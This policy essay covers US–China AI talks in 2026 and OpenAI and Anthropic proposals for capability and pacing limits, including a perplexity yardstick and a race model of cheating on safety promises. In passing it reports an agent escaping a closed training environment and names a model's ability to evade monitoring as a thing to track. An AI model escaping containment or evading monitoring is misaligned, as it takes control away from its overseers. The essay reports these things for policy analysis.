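Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI at their Washington summit in September 2026. The two governments agreed to a dialogue on its risks and benefits, which would meet by November, and to a communication channel for incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that Trump had called beating China the main thing that matters in the AI race. It remained unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to disclose.

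The White House said the United States and China had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese account, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), uses "artificial intelligence" throughout. The American term makes intentions harder to judge, because officials who say "super intelligence" may mean a hypothetical system far beyond human ability or the software in a delivery robot.

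Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how it would work. The United States had tightened its limits on exports of advanced chips shortly before the meeting, according to *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (BigGo Finance, 2026).

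The incident channel may be the most useful result. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese hospital during a badly configured test, officials in Beijing might take it for an attack by the American state, and a call could prevent retaliation. The military understanding, if it holds, would remove one way for a race to end in disaster. But *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Bessent as saying the understanding had nothing to do with competition. Neither agreement limits how fast anyone develops general models or calls for a country to choose applications over the frontier.

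### Limits the laboratories might share

In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed something closer to a limit on the race itself. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, suggested that developers agree not to exceed certain capability levels until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman added that limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people should evolve over time, and that passing each limit should require proof of adequate safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports their argument that cautious laboratories need shared rules to avoid falling behind. OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a closed training environment, and said the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

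The post does not set an initial limit or say who would check compliance and punish breaches. The race model shows why this gap is serious. Suppose both teams promise complete safety, the leader is ahead by 0.4 and enmity is 0.8. If the laggard keeps its promise, the leader wins and the laggard gets 0.2. If the laggard secretly cuts its safety to just under 0.6, it wins and gets almost 0.6. Cheating therefore gains it about 0.4, so if inspectors would catch half of all cheats, the penalty must be at least about 0.8 to deter it. Lower enmity would reduce the need for enforcement. At an enmity of 0.4, keeping the promise is worth 0.6, so cheating gains nothing.

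A limit also lets followers catch up while the leaders wait. If two laboratories reached the limit together and it then lapsed, neither could take time for safety work without falling behind. This is a good reason to require proof of safeguards before each step, as Altman and Brockman propose, instead of setting an end date for the limit. But in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), Stephen Downes, a Canadian education researcher, calls their principles a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

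OpenAI's other plans support some of that scepticism. In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for shared international standards and listed building an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals. An automated researcher is the application most likely to speed up general progress.

As a yardstick, Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. If the model gave probability pᵢ to the i-th word (strictly, token) before seeing it, its perplexity over N tokens is

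exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8, and one that gives each a quarter has a perplexity of 4, so lower is better. The logarithm of perplexity is the pretraining loss.

Amodei proposed a speed limit on AI development on the same day that Altman and Brockman published their proposal. He was concerned that models might soon build stronger successors without people. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. The delays are small, but Anthropic imposed them on itself while its rivals were free to continue.

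On 4 December Kaplan replied by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. He welcomed shared measures for pacing but raised three problems with relying on loss. The most telling one concerns reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

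Kaplan also argued that developers could worsen their perplexity score without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A laboratory could remove the letter Z from the training text, and the model would score badly on ordinary writing but could surely still be very capable. They still consider a perplexity limit better than nothing, though weaker than other ways of slowing progress. Pachocki had already conceded that his measure ignored advances made after pretraining, so the two companies disagree more about how far to rely on the number than about the facts.

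Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, where he thinks the risk of misalignment may be greater. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. These environments often teach skills that customers buy, such as writing code, so a laboratory under such a limit could present much of its work as product development. Money from adoption programmes would then flow towards the least restricted part of frontier research.

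*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports another warning from Anthropic, that laboratories could use the time gained by a limit on pretraining to find better training methods. Pachocki expects a burst of such discoveries as early as 2027, with AI contributing. Kaplan would therefore track three things besides loss: how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. A company that sold only narrow tools would have little trouble with any of these, but one that sold coding agents to many software firms would have to report on all three.
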